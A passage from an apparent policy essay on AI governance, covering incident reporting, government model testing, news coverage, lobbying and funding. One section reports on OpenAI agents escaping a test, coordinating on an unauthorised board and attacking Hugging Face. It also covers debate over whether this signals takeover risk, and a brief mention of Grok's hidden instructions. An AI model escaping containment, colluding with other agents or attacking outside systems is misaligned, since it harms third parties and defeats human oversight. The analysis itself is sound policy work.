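New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running the states' schemes. California's SB 53 has no such charge, so the state's Office of Emergency Services, whose usual work includes responding to wildfires and earthquakes, has to pay for the expertise it needs from its own budget.

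### What California has learned

The public doesn't know how many incident reports California has received, because the reports are confidential and the first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. The Office is allowed to share individual reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, so officials could already be using them without the public knowing.

If Pho is right about the Hugging Face attack, the first summary need not include the most widely reported AI incident of 2026. The state could truthfully report that it reviewed no critical safety incidents that year, which would mislead readers who took it to mean that nothing serious had happened.

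### What Brussels asked, and what it got

The European Commission has said more about what it knows, some of which comes from the formal requests for information that its AI Office began sending to developers in August.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor a model after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab 48 reports instead that the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about safety and security. One of the accounts may have merged the two sets, so it's unclear how many companies answered questions about safety.

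A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine, and if the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other developers' models, according to Mätzler. Officials can use these to check a developer's account against someone else's.

Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, announced the requests at a summit in Dublin in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

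Virkkunen was franker in Lisbon a few weeks later. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports as the law requires, but that these hadn't given the Commission an overall picture. On 6 November the Commission therefore sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which had happened in Europe. She said that the Commission had sometimes learned of incidents from the press.

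This is the best public evidence so far on whether mandatory reporting works, and it isn't encouraging. The companies reported and officials read the reports, yet months after the first incidents the Commission still couldn't say how many there had been. Its problem was a lack of basic facts, which it depended on companies to supply, rather than an overload of information. One explanation Virkkunen offered is that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, which no reporting deadline can fix. That strengthens the case for OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring.

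Some lawyers argue that the AI Act didn't cover the incidents because it applies only to models already on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who responds that the rules don't apply during testing but start to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as he said happened with Hugging Face. Under the official's reading, a developer can't be sure that a test is exempt until it is over. A court may have to decide which reading is correct.

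Punto Informatico and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) both describe the Commission as investigating the two companies. Virkkunen claimed less in November, saying that requests for information always come first and that an investigation is possible later. The Commission hasn't published the companies' answers.

### Learning by testing

Officials can learn some things about a model by running it themselves, without asking the company. In November 2023, Britain set up the AI Safety Institute to do this, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States created its own institute within its standards agency, NIST, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

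The British and American institutes were both set up to test unreleased models by agreement with the developers, and neither began with a legal right to demand access. Leading companies agreed in principle to government testing at a summit in England in 2023, but Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute anything close to access before release. Access improved in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to let the American institute test major new models before and after release. The two institutes jointly published results for an Anthropic model that November and an OpenAI model in December.

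Government testers can get much more access than customers do. In September 2025, OpenAI said it had given the British institute versions of its models without the usual safeguards, along with internal guidance on what the safeguards should block. The institute's testers sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. CAISI found an attack that could take over another user's session with one of OpenAI's products about half the time, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaw within one business day. These are OpenAI's accounts, and a company is more likely to describe tests that ended well.

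Testing can show officials what a model can do, but they still need reports to learn what the company did. Officials couldn't have learned from testing a finished model what OpenAI's staff noticed in May or why the staff let a test continue. The British institute also said in 2024 that it is not a regulator, doesn't certify models as safe and leaves release decisions to the developers.

What the institutes publish depends partly on how they got the model. The British institute has published some results for named models and pooled others to show general trends. In September 2025, CAISI published a detailed and unflattering comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. It needed no permission because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. Testers who depend on a company's invitation may be more tactful, as with METR and Redwood.

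The EU has stronger formal powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself and require the provider to give it access, including to source code. The usefulness of that power depends on the ability of the people who use it.

### The difference in resources

The British institute says it has £66 million a year in funding, or about $90 million, and more than 100 technical staff. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or about $37 million a day. At that rate, OpenAI spent as much as the British institute's annual budget about every two and a half days, and as much as the American institute's every six or seven hours.

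The comparison somewhat exaggerates the disadvantage. Testing a model costs far less than training one, and the British institute can use government supercomputers that don't appear in its budget. But the institutes have to test models from several developers at once, while competing with those developers for engineers. A tester skilled enough to find a flaw in a frontier model could usually earn several times as much at the company that made it.

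### Should the reports be secret?

People are more candid when it won't harm them. NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and other aviation workers since 1976. The aviation regulator generally doesn't punish an accidental violation if the person responsible reports it within ten days, and NASA removes names before it releases the reports. The system has collected reports of a very large number of near misses that inspectors wouldn't have seen. An AI developer might similarly tell officials about a worrying test result if it knew the result wouldn't soon be used against it in a lawsuit.

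Security is the other reason for secrecy. SB 53 states that publishing such reports could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident.

The same law also says that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". If both the reports and officials' responses are secret, voters can't tell whether officials read the reports and act on them. Publication can also put pressure on companies without any action by a regulator. A 1986 law made American factories disclose the toxic chemicals they released. The economist James Hamilton found that when the first figures came out in 1989, the companies concerned lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value that day.

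Aviation's compromise of publishing reports without names is harder to copy for AI, because only a handful of companies could have had a given incident, while thousands of pilots could have made a given mistake. A summary detailed enough to be useful may let readers of technology news identify the company, so officials will be tempted to leave the details out.

They could instead publish a named account of each incident once the company has fixed the flaws. This would address most of the security concerns, but the company might still fear lawsuits. New York may be the first to try something similar, because the RAISE Act lets the new office write rules requiring developers to publish more, including information after a critical safety incident.

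## How does news about AI reach people, and who pays to shape it?

When California publishes its anonymised summary of AI incidents in 2027, voters will hear about it from journalists, campaigns, chatbots or relatives, and hardly any will read it themselves. They will have to decide how much to believe. They may do this better than one would expect, because voters who know what a speaker wants can often judge a claim without knowing the details.

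### Voting without the details

In November 1988, Californians voted on five complicated and partly contradictory measures to reform car insurance. Insurers spent more than $60 million on the campaign, much of it against Proposition 103, which would force them to cut their prices. For *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) asked 339 people leaving the polls in Los Angeles County how they had voted, what they knew about the measures, and where they thought the insurance industry stood.

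Voters who knew little about the measures voted much like well-informed ones only if they knew the insurance industry's position. A driver who wanted cheaper insurance could take the industry's opposition to a measure as a reason to vote for it, so a cue can be useful even when it comes from someone whose interests conflict with the voter's.

The result is encouraging, but the survey can't show that the cue caused the votes, because people who knew the industry's position may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. The knowledge score also overstated how much people knew if they skipped questions. Lupia compared other voters with well-informed ones, assuming that the well-informed were better at voting in line with their preferences. When researchers tested that assumption on Proposition 7, a later Californian ballot measure, voters who knew more were no better at doing so.

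### When to believe a speaker

Lupia and Mathew McCubbins worked out a more general theory in their 1998 book *The Democratic Dilemma*, which Lupia (2004) summarises in a set of slides. In their theory, a voter has two options, and a speaker calls one of them "better" or "worse". The speaker may be lying, and the voter is unsure what he wants or knows. When she has nothing else to go on, he can persuade her only if she thinks he shares her interests and knows something she doesn't.

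A listener who doubts that a speaker shares her interests can still believe him when lying would hurt him or when someone is likely to check what he says. Suppose a company would gain $10 million by misleading voters about a bill. If someone exposes the lie in time, the company gains nothing and loses $20 million from damage to its reputation. At a 30% chance of exposure, the company still gains $1 million on average by lying (0.7 × $10 million − 0.3 × $20 million). At 40%, it loses $2 million on average. A voter who knows that reporters are checking the company's claims can therefore trust those claims more, even if she never reads the reporters' work.

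Lupia and McCubbins add that a speaker can show he is serious by visibly spending effort or money. A company that spends $5 million opposing a bill presumably expects to lose at least that much if the bill passes. The spending indicates how much the company has at stake, but a voter still has to work out whether she shares the company's interests.

Developers' positions on AI bills are harder to interpret than the insurers' were. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. Anthropic, which had obtained amendments to SB 1047, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and a year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53. These companies know better than anyone what compliance would cost them. But a developer may support a law because it thinks the public needs it, which is the only reason that would interest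 Denise, or because its competitors would find the law harder to obey, or because a mild law will head off a harsher one.

A developer's opposition to an AI bill can be better evidence of whether the bill is strict than its support. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all AI bills are strict and half are weak, and that a developer endorses 60% of the strict ones and 80% of the weak ones. Its endorsement lowers the chance that a bill is strict from 50% to 43%. If another developer opposes 90% of strict bills and 30% of weak ones, its opposition raises that chance from 50% to 75%. A strict bill can still be a bad one, and a company may oppose it for that reason.

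Claims about what a bill says are easier to check than forecasts of its effects. Anyone can look up whether SB 53 requires a permit, so a company would be foolish to lie about it. But if a company predicts that a bill will drive start-ups out of California, nobody can check that in advance, and there is no penalty if the forecast turns out wrong.

AI company employees' shares and salaries give them reason to protect their employer, so a warning that costs them money is more believable than praise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take back departing employees' shares. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former staff of AI companies signed a letter supporting SB 1047, which several of their employers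 opposed.

Kokotajlo's willingness to lose the money is strong evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right. Sincere people can misjudge risks, and colleagues who thought he had misjudged this one had no reason to write an open letter saying so.

People can use a cue, such as a company's endorsement of a bill, only if it reaches them. Californians in 1988 could hardly avoid the insurers' advertisements, but in March 2026 fewer than half of American voters had heard of Anthropic, so its endorsement of a bill can't have guided most of them.

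### How much AI news is about risk

Researchers have counted news stories about AI in several ways, and their results are less consistent than they first appear. Most of the studies end in 2024 or 2025, so they don't include coverage of the Hugging Face attack or the White House accord.

Articles related to AI risk grew from 0.31% of everything in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with the sharpest rise after 2022, according to *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026). But other AI news may have grown faster than news of AI incidents. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which tracks media reports automatically, shows that incidents have received more attention lately but make up a smaller share of all AI news than before.

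*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort 31,252 articles from outlets in six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. About 40% reported some harm from AI. The table shows the kinds of harm covered in articles from American outlets. An article can count in several rows, and the last two columns exclude outlets that are only mildly partisan.

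| Kind of harm | All US outlets | Left-wing outlets | Right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, inequality, environment | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| Malicious use | 31% | 36% | 43% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20% | 25% | 36% |
| Misinformation | 20% | 22% | 21% |

Left-wing and right-wing news outlets often meant different things when they wrote about the same AI harm. In covering discrimination, left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, while right-wing outlets reported on Google's Gemini drawing America's founding fathers as people of colour. In covering malicious use, each side worried that AI would spread the other's propaganda.

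Another 20% of the American articles that reported a harm covered AI systems' failures, limitations and safety. If 40% of American AI stories reported a harm, as in the whole sample, this category made up about 8% of all American AI stories. It includes everything from unreliable chatbots to human extinction. In the examples that Allaham and colleagues give, left-wing outlets wrote about unreliable chatbots and right-wing outlets wrote about human extinction. Paywalls kept many articles out of the sample, so it reflects what people can read for free, which may be close to what most voters see.

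*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) found that North American news was more negative about AI than news from China, India and the Middle East, but less negative about AI than about other subjects. The study used two language models to identify the lesson of each of 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations in these regions. Of the North American articles about AI, 33% were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions and 41% of North American articles on other subjects. Cautionary lessons were also more common in the North American articles about AI, by 15 percentage points, but the gap fell to 5 points after adjusting for tone. Part of the original gap may come from the comparison group, because the Chinese state owns several English-language papers, which have reasons to prefer good news.

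*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* examined 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 and classed 18% as positive, 5% as negative and the rest as neutral. These figures don't contradict the 40% above, because an article can report a harm under a positive headline. Two of the five main themes in the headlines were stocks and market forecasts, and a third combined healthcare with business, so someone who only skims headlines would mostly learn that AI is a growing industry.

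### Who gets quoted

Companies supply much of the news about themselves. In 2018, the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reported that nearly 60% of AI articles in six British outlets were about new products, announcements and other industry initiatives. More recently, Tech Policy Press's *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* found that many of the people the *New York Times* quoted on AI came from commercial technology companies.

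The choice of sources seems to affect the tone of AI coverage. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) studied 208 articles from the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* and found that the tone was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools. This may be partly because reporters look for fewer critics when a product is harmless. The articles date from the year to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The three newspapers were more cautious than their reputation for hype suggests. *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (Constructive Institute, 2026) found that trade publications were more positive than national news media, which wrote more about employees and regulation. It recommended quoting more types of people and testing companies' promises in practice.

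News coverage is also concentrated on a few companies. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a study of 12,000 articles from 2025 by Carma, which sells media measurement, found that OpenAI received 22% of all coverage of AI companies, compared with 4% for Anthropic. Sam Altman received a third of the coverage of AI leaders. Name recognition is evidently not proportional to coverage, because a few months later only about one and a half times as many voters recognized OpenAI as Anthropic, though by then Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had put it in the news.

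### Local news and data centres

Local journalists mostly encounter AI in the form of data centres. *Local Community Opposition to Data Centers Is Clear and Growing* (2026) found 1,707 meetings that discussed data centres in American local government records, with attention rising steeply. Reporters have followed with their own coverage. Berger's *Local news coverage shows Trump's pledge to electricity ratepayers doesn't scratch the surface of the problem*, an article for the progressive watchdog Media Matters, uses local stories to argue that residents' objections go well beyond electricity bills.

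Little systematic evidence exists on local coverage, and much of it comes from people who have taken a side. Journalists admit that they are learning as they report. In an article on local coverage of data centres, the Indianapolis newsroom Mirror Indy acknowledged that no local newsroom can yet claim complete expertise on the subject. An editor quoted in the article complained that many of the deals seem to be made in private.

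Heath Haussamen, a New Mexico journalist, told Columbia Journalism Review that at least some big companies look for "news deserts", places with no local reporters, to build in because they will face less scrutiny there. That is his inference about their motives. Land and power also tend to be cheap in these thinly populated places, so finding data centres where newspapers have closed wouldn't prove him right.

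National outlets can present a local dispute as a national threat. Media Matters' *Fox Business is framing local data center opposition as a threat* describes Fox Business presenting residents' resistance as a danger to America in its AI race with China. In one case, the channel aired claims that Chinese money might be behind opposition in Utah, while acknowledging that nobody had independently verified them.

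### Rogue machines or a careless company

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, headlines warned that the machines had gone rogue. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks that was the wrong story. She is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. In an interview for PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she argued that the agents did what their training had prepared them to do. She said OpenAI had trained them to attack computer systems, set them an impossible hacking task, and put them in an insecure environment where nobody was watching.

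Many readers found the agents' messages to each other the most disturbing part, especially talk of making sacrifices for the group. Khlaaf thought this too had an ordinary explanation, since companies train agents to cooperate and advertise the fact. The language reminded her of hackers' message boards from the early 2000s, which may well have been in the training data. She would want to see that data, and what the training rewarded, before concluding that the agents intended anything. She thinks OpenAI benefits from talk of rogue machines because it makes the models look powerful and the company look less responsible for what they do.

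Khlaaf's interviewer raised the opposing view by quoting Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside evaluators who investigated the attack. Cotra had written that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and that she wasn't sure there would be another warning before it was too late. Khlaaf replied that the evaluators had jumped to conclusions. She said they had seen the agents' messages and reasoning but not the system logs.

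About 700 agents exchanged messages on a board nobody had authorised, then joined an attack on a company that had nothing to do with their task. Their developer had neither asked for this nor stopped it. People who see this as a control problem can argue from those facts without showing that the agents were conscious or malicious. Cotra also expects the agents to improve very quickly, so a barrier that would have held in July might not hold next year.

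Khlaaf is right that negligence played a large part. If anything, she understated it by calling the agents unmonitored, because security alerts had led OpenAI's staff to one of the tests in June and they let it continue. Her suspicion of OpenAI's motives is less convincing, since the company said publicly that the incident "should never have occurred". Cotra's 50% is an intuition about how far along we are, which nobody has measured.

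Khlaaf and Cotra disagree most about whether good engineering would be enough. Running the same agents in a properly sealed and monitored environment could provide some evidence. If the agents didn't try to get out, that would favour Khlaaf's account. If they kept trying and failed, Khlaaf would be right that OpenAI could have prevented the attack, but Cotra would still have reason to worry about more capable agents.

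A voter could accept either account and support much the same law. Khlaaf herself wants compulsory audits by people the company doesn't choose, with access to everything they need. She says anyone who really believes the models are that dangerous should be proposing rules as strict as those for nuclear power.

### Advertisements and influencers

In late 2025, Meta ran commercials about what its data centres do for small towns. According to Narrative Strategies' *Data centers are a local political issue with national consequences*, the campaign cost more than $6 million and ran in places such as Des Moines, Tallahassee and Salt Lake City. All three are state capitals, so some of the intended viewers were probably legislators.

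Viewers of those commercials at least knew who was paying. That November, Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to a super PAC that spends on candidates, announced a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy. The super PAC has to disclose its donors to the Federal Election Commission, but a nonprofit of this kind doesn't have to name its donors publicly. The most useful thing Lupia's voters could learn from an advertisement was that insurers opposed the measure. Viewers can't learn which interests are behind an advertisement if all they see is a group's patriotic name.

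Paid influencers are even harder to recognise. US consumer law requires them to disclose when a company pays them to promote a product, but the Federal Election Commission didn't require them to disclose payments for political posts when it last revised its rules on internet advertising. Groups on different sides of the AI debate fund influencers. The Future of Life Institute, which wants much stricter control of AI, has a programme that funds video-makers and other online creators to cover the risks. The money may not change what a creator says if she already holds a view, but it can help her say it more often and with better production.

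### Who funds the experts and the journalists

Think tanks and newsrooms also receive money from people with strong views on AI. The largest AI-safety funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and it publishes a database of its grants.

| Who paid | Who received it | How much | When |
|---|---|---|---|
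| Open Philanthropy | Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55 million | 2019 |
| Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency founder | Future of Life Institute | about $665 million, in cryptocurrency | 2021 |
| Open Philanthropy | RAND, a think tank that advises the US government | more than $15 million | 2023 |
| OpenAI | American Journalism Project, which funds local news | $5 million, plus up to $5 million in credits | 2023 |
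| OpenAI and Microsoft | Lenfest Institute, for AI projects at local newspapers | up to $10 million, half of it in credits | 2024 |
| OpenAI | News Corp, owner of the *Wall Street Journal* | reportedly over $250 million across five years | 2024 |

OpenAI is paying News Corp to use its articles, whereas Georgetown received a gift. Companies and safety donors overlap, because Moskovitz, a safety donor, was an early investor in Anthropic. Technology companies also pay for policy research. ITIF, the think tank that polled Americans on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, lists several of the largest among its supporters.

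Safety donors also fund people working in policy and journalism. Open Philanthropy has supported the Horizon Institute, which pays for fellows to work on technology policy in Washington. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose funders include Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, pays for reporters to spend time in established newsrooms.

This funding doesn't prove that recipients write what their funders want. Donors tend to choose people who already agree with them, so a think tank's conclusions may match its donor's views without any pressure. But donors still decide whose research gets done. A newspaper with a Tarbell fellow will publish more about AI than it would otherwise, and readers can't easily tell which other subject has one fewer reporter as a result.

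Disclosure helps readers when it appears next to the claim. Pew Research Center highlighted an analysis that found the *Washington Post*'s opinion section had supported data centres without disclosing the business interests of the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos. His ownership of the paper and his connection to Amazon are well known, but without disclosure readers have to remember them as they read.

### Asking a chatbot

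In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2025, 9% of American adults said they got news from AI chatbots at least sometimes, and 75% said they never did. More people seem to consult chatbots around elections. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute found that in the week before the 2024 general election, 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used one to look for information relevant to their vote. Among Americans who don't use chatbots, 45% told Pew that doubts about accuracy were a major reason, and another 30% said they were a minor one.

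Luettgau and colleagues also ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. Those who discussed political questions with a chatbot learned about as much as those who searched the internet themselves. Chatbots could therefore reduce rational ignorance, because they can cut ten hours of reading to ten minutes. If Denise asked a chatbot whether California can shut down a dangerous model, and it looked up SB 53, she could correct her main misconception before her next customer came in.

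People who ask a chatbot about the news might get a bad answer. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a test in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 chatbot answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources. AI policy is hard for chatbots to describe accurately because bills change from month to month, and a chatbot that relies on its training data would fluently describe an old version of the FRONTIER Act.

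Business deals partly determine which sources chatbots draw on. The Decoder's *One in four quotes in AI chatbot responses comes from journalism* reports that Muck Rack, a public relations database, analysed 15 million citations and found that Reuters came first and trade publications did particularly well. In Britain, the think tank IPPR (2026) collected answers from ChatGPT and Gemini and found that the BBC was missing from all of them. IPPR blamed unclear rules under which AI companies pay some outlets, use others for free and leave out those that block access. The licence fees in the table above may therefore affect the news that chatbots give to people who have never bought a newspaper.

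Chatbot makers also have a stake in some of their chatbots' answers. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who owns its developer, spread misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the line. That July, a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions on subjects like abortion. Users found out in both cases because Grok displayed its instructions or searches. A developer that trained the same preference into a model would leave much less evidence. Cablefax (2026) reported in July that the Federal Trade Commission had proposed a policy statement warning that companies which steer their AI systems towards undisclosed ideological goals may be deceiving consumers, so companies caught doing this would also risk a penalty.

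DarkBench, a set of 660 test prompts that researchers published in 2025, includes some that check whether a chatbot favours its own developer's products. Checking whether a chatbot is also biased about its developer's record would need a different test, though not a difficult one. Testers could ask each company's chatbot the same factual questions about every company's incidents and legal duties, and check the answers against public records. Some chatbots will be less accurate about every company, and some companies' records will be harder to get right. To adjust for both, testers could calculate how much more often a chatbot leaves out its own maker's failures than other companies' chatbots do, then subtract the same difference for failures unrelated to its maker.

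## How do legislators learn about AI, and from whom?

Legislators learn much of what they know about AI from people who want something from them. A member of Congress may hear from a developer's lobbyist, a safety campaigner and a worried constituent in one morning, and rarely has time to check their claims. Economists usually treat lobbyists as advisers with an interest in the outcome. Some political scientists think lobbyists are closer to unpaid staff who help legislators pursue goals they already had. Others point out that legislators often pay little attention to a subject until somebody complains.

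### What a biased adviser can credibly say

A developer's lobbyist usually knows more about the company's models than a senator does, and may want weaker rules than she would choose if she knew as much. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much such an adviser can tell a decision-maker who has only the adviser's word, when misleading her carries no penalty. The analysis does not cover test scores that a developer can prove.

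An example in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) can be adapted to AI. Suppose the danger from a new model is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. The senator wants a rule exactly as strict as the danger requires. The lobbyist knows the danger and wants the rule to be 10 points less strict. Their losses grow with the square of the rule's distance from what each wants, so large misses matter much more to them than small ones.

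If the senator believed whatever number he gave her, he would report the danger as 10 points lower than it is. Once she learned to add 10 back, he would start taking off 20, and his numbers would soon be useless to her. But he can credibly tell her whether the danger is above or below 70. She then sets the rule at the middle of the range he names, which is 35 if he says "below" and 85 if he says "above". When the danger is exactly 70, he wants a rule of 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85. He prefers 35 when the danger is lower than 70 and 85 when it is higher, so he has no reason to lie.

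For an adviser who wants weaker rules, the dividing line is at:

50 + 2 × (gap between what the adviser and the senator want)

Once the gap reaches 25 points, the line reaches 100 and nothing he says is credible. When the gap is small enough, he can credibly use more than two grades.

| Gap | What the adviser can credibly report | Share of the senator's uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | The exact danger | 100% |
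| 5 points | One of three grades | 81% |
| 10 points | Above or below 70 | 63% |
| 25 points or more | Nothing | 0% |

(Uncertainty here means variance, as in the formula for voters' attention.)

The senator learns more from the lobbyist's warnings than from his reassurances. A warning that the danger is above 70 narrows it to a 30-point range, while a reassurance that it is below 70 leaves a 70-point range. For a campaigner who wants rules 10 points stricter than the senator does, the dividing line is 30, so she learns more from a reassurance that the danger is below 30 than from a warning that it is above.

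The lobbyist's bias doesn't weaken the rule on average. The senator sets it at 35 seven times in ten and at 85 three times in ten, which averages 50, the same as the average danger. The bias only makes the rule match the danger less closely, which hurts both of them. But this result depends on the senator knowing how biased he is. If she thinks his advice is neutral, she will end up with weaker rules than she wants.

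An adviser who always recommends the same thing can still be useful on a narrower question. Suppose a campaign group wants a senator to sponsor one of two AI bills and doesn't care which. Its advice to sponsor one is worthless, because the group would say that anyway, but it has no reason to mislead her about which bill she would like better. In Wolitzky's version, a seller who honestly tells a buyer which of two goods is better raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds, and the buyer gains too.

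Hearing from several advisers can help even more. If two of them know the truth, the senator can ask each separately and threaten, if their answers differ, to do something both would hate. Wolitzky concedes that this may not be realistic. A senator can hardly threaten to pass a terrible law, and a campaigner seldom knows what a company knows about its own unreleased model.

### Free help for allies

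Lobbyists mostly talk to legislators who already agree with them. This has puzzled researchers since the 1960s, because lobbyists who mainly wanted to persuade would spend their time on undecided legislators. Vote buying doesn't explain the pattern well either. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) cites a careful study of two American farm bills, in which farm groups appeared to win votes with extra donations of only $180 and $130, sums that seem too small to buy a legislator's vote.

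Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists do work that legislators lack the time to do themselves. A legislator cares about many issues and has time for few of them, while a lobbyist specialises. He can supply research, draft an amendment or a speech, and tell her which colleagues are undecided. She then does more on the issue, which can make her seem to be working for him when she is pursuing her own aims with his help.

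Suppose a legislator's office has 40 hours of staff time a week for policy and spends 8 of them on AI. If a lobbyist did 10 hours of the office's work and its priorities stayed the same, AI would get only 2 of the extra hours. Lobbyists can usually add more time to their issue by working on it alongside the staff. If the lobbyist works an hour for every hour the staff spend on AI, his 8 hours bring the total to 16. The office may also move staff to AI from other subjects, because each hour they spend on it now achieves twice as much.

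This theory predicts that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most, especially those who run the relevant committees, seldom approach undecided legislators, and leave opponents alone. It also explains why legislators welcome research groups that have no money or votes to offer. Applied to AI, it implies that developers and safety groups would each make their own allies more expert, while legislators who had never thought about AI would hear little from either.

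Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change legislators' minds, but think the conditions for it are uncommon. Those conditions may be more common for AI than for farm subsidies, because many legislators haven't yet taken a position on AI that would identify them as allies or opponents.

### Waiting for a complaint

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared two ways for Congress to supervise government agencies. With "police patrols", legislators look for problems by examining agencies' work themselves. With "fire alarms", they give citizens and interest groups ways to complain, and investigate when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly preferred fire alarms, and that critics mistook this preference for neglect of oversight. They reasoned that legislators earn voters' gratitude by responding to complaints,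 and that patrols waste time on matters that bother nobody.

The same reasoning applies to AI companies. If an AI prescription checker harmed one of Denise's customers, she could call her representative in Congress, who might look into it. But this works only if someone outside the company notices the harm. Hugging Face could raise the alarm about the attack in July 2026, but nobody outside OpenAI could have complained about the messages its agents exchanged in May. If the harm is catastrophic, the alarm may also come too late to help.

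Legislators don't always act on an alarm. Hall and Miler note that challenging an agency takes legislators a lot of time and brings them little reward, and they argue that lobbyists subsidise those who are willing to try. An incident can therefore put AI on the agenda, but what legislators learn about it depends partly on which groups have facts and draft questions ready.

### Small offices and many subjects

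A member of the US House may employ up to 18 permanent staff, split between Washington and the home district. Most of them answer letters, manage the member's schedule or help constituents with federal agencies. A typical policy aide covers several subjects and leaves within a few years, often for a better-paid job outside Congress, taking what she has learned with her. In a 2017 survey of senior staff by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, 83% thought it very important for staff to have the knowledge and skills their work requires, but only 15% were very satisfied that they did.

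Congress once had its own technology experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995, when a new Republican majority was cutting costs. The office had about 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year. A joint board of members from both parties supervised its roughly 750 studies. Congress still has the Congressional Research Service, and the Government Accountability Office set up a science and technology team in 2019, but both cover many other subjects.

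Fellowships fill part of the gap. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973, and TechCongress has placed technologists there since 2016. A fellow who costs the office nothing resembles the subsidy Hall and Deardorff describe, so it matters who pays the fellow. Fellows aren't lobbyists, though, because they take instructions from the legislator. An office whose only AI expert is on a one-year fellowship will have to find another when the fellowship ends.

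British politicians have even less help. Leticia García Martínez, who briefs them for the campaign group ControlAI, found that MPs typically have three to five staff, who mostly deal with constituents' problems. Some members of the House of Lords have none. Parliament also has research services. Before a debate in January 2026, the House of Lords Library published a 15-minute guide to the risk of losing control of AI. It explained how a system might come to evade oversight, set out the disagreement among experts, and said that experts agreed current systems couldn't undermine human control. The guide is clear and balanced, but it needed updating after July's attack.

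Surveys provide little evidence of what legislators know about AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, emailed 7,355 American state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices, or just under 2%. The questions covered knowledge of AI as well as opinions. The sample roughly matched state legislators as a whole in traits such as party, but those who answered an optional survey on AI policy are probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't. The respondents also answered almost a year before ChatGPT came out.

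In four case studies of state laws, Jacobson and colleagues found that early AI bills often won votes from both parties, partly because legislators deferred to academics and other experts whom neither side distrusted. Advocates could also present a bill as a matter of insurance, policing or employment, whichever made it easiest to pass. That choice affects what legislators learn, since an insurance committee hears from insurers and a policing committee hears from the police. As lobbying became better organised and the proposals tougher, the parties found it harder to agree.

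### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

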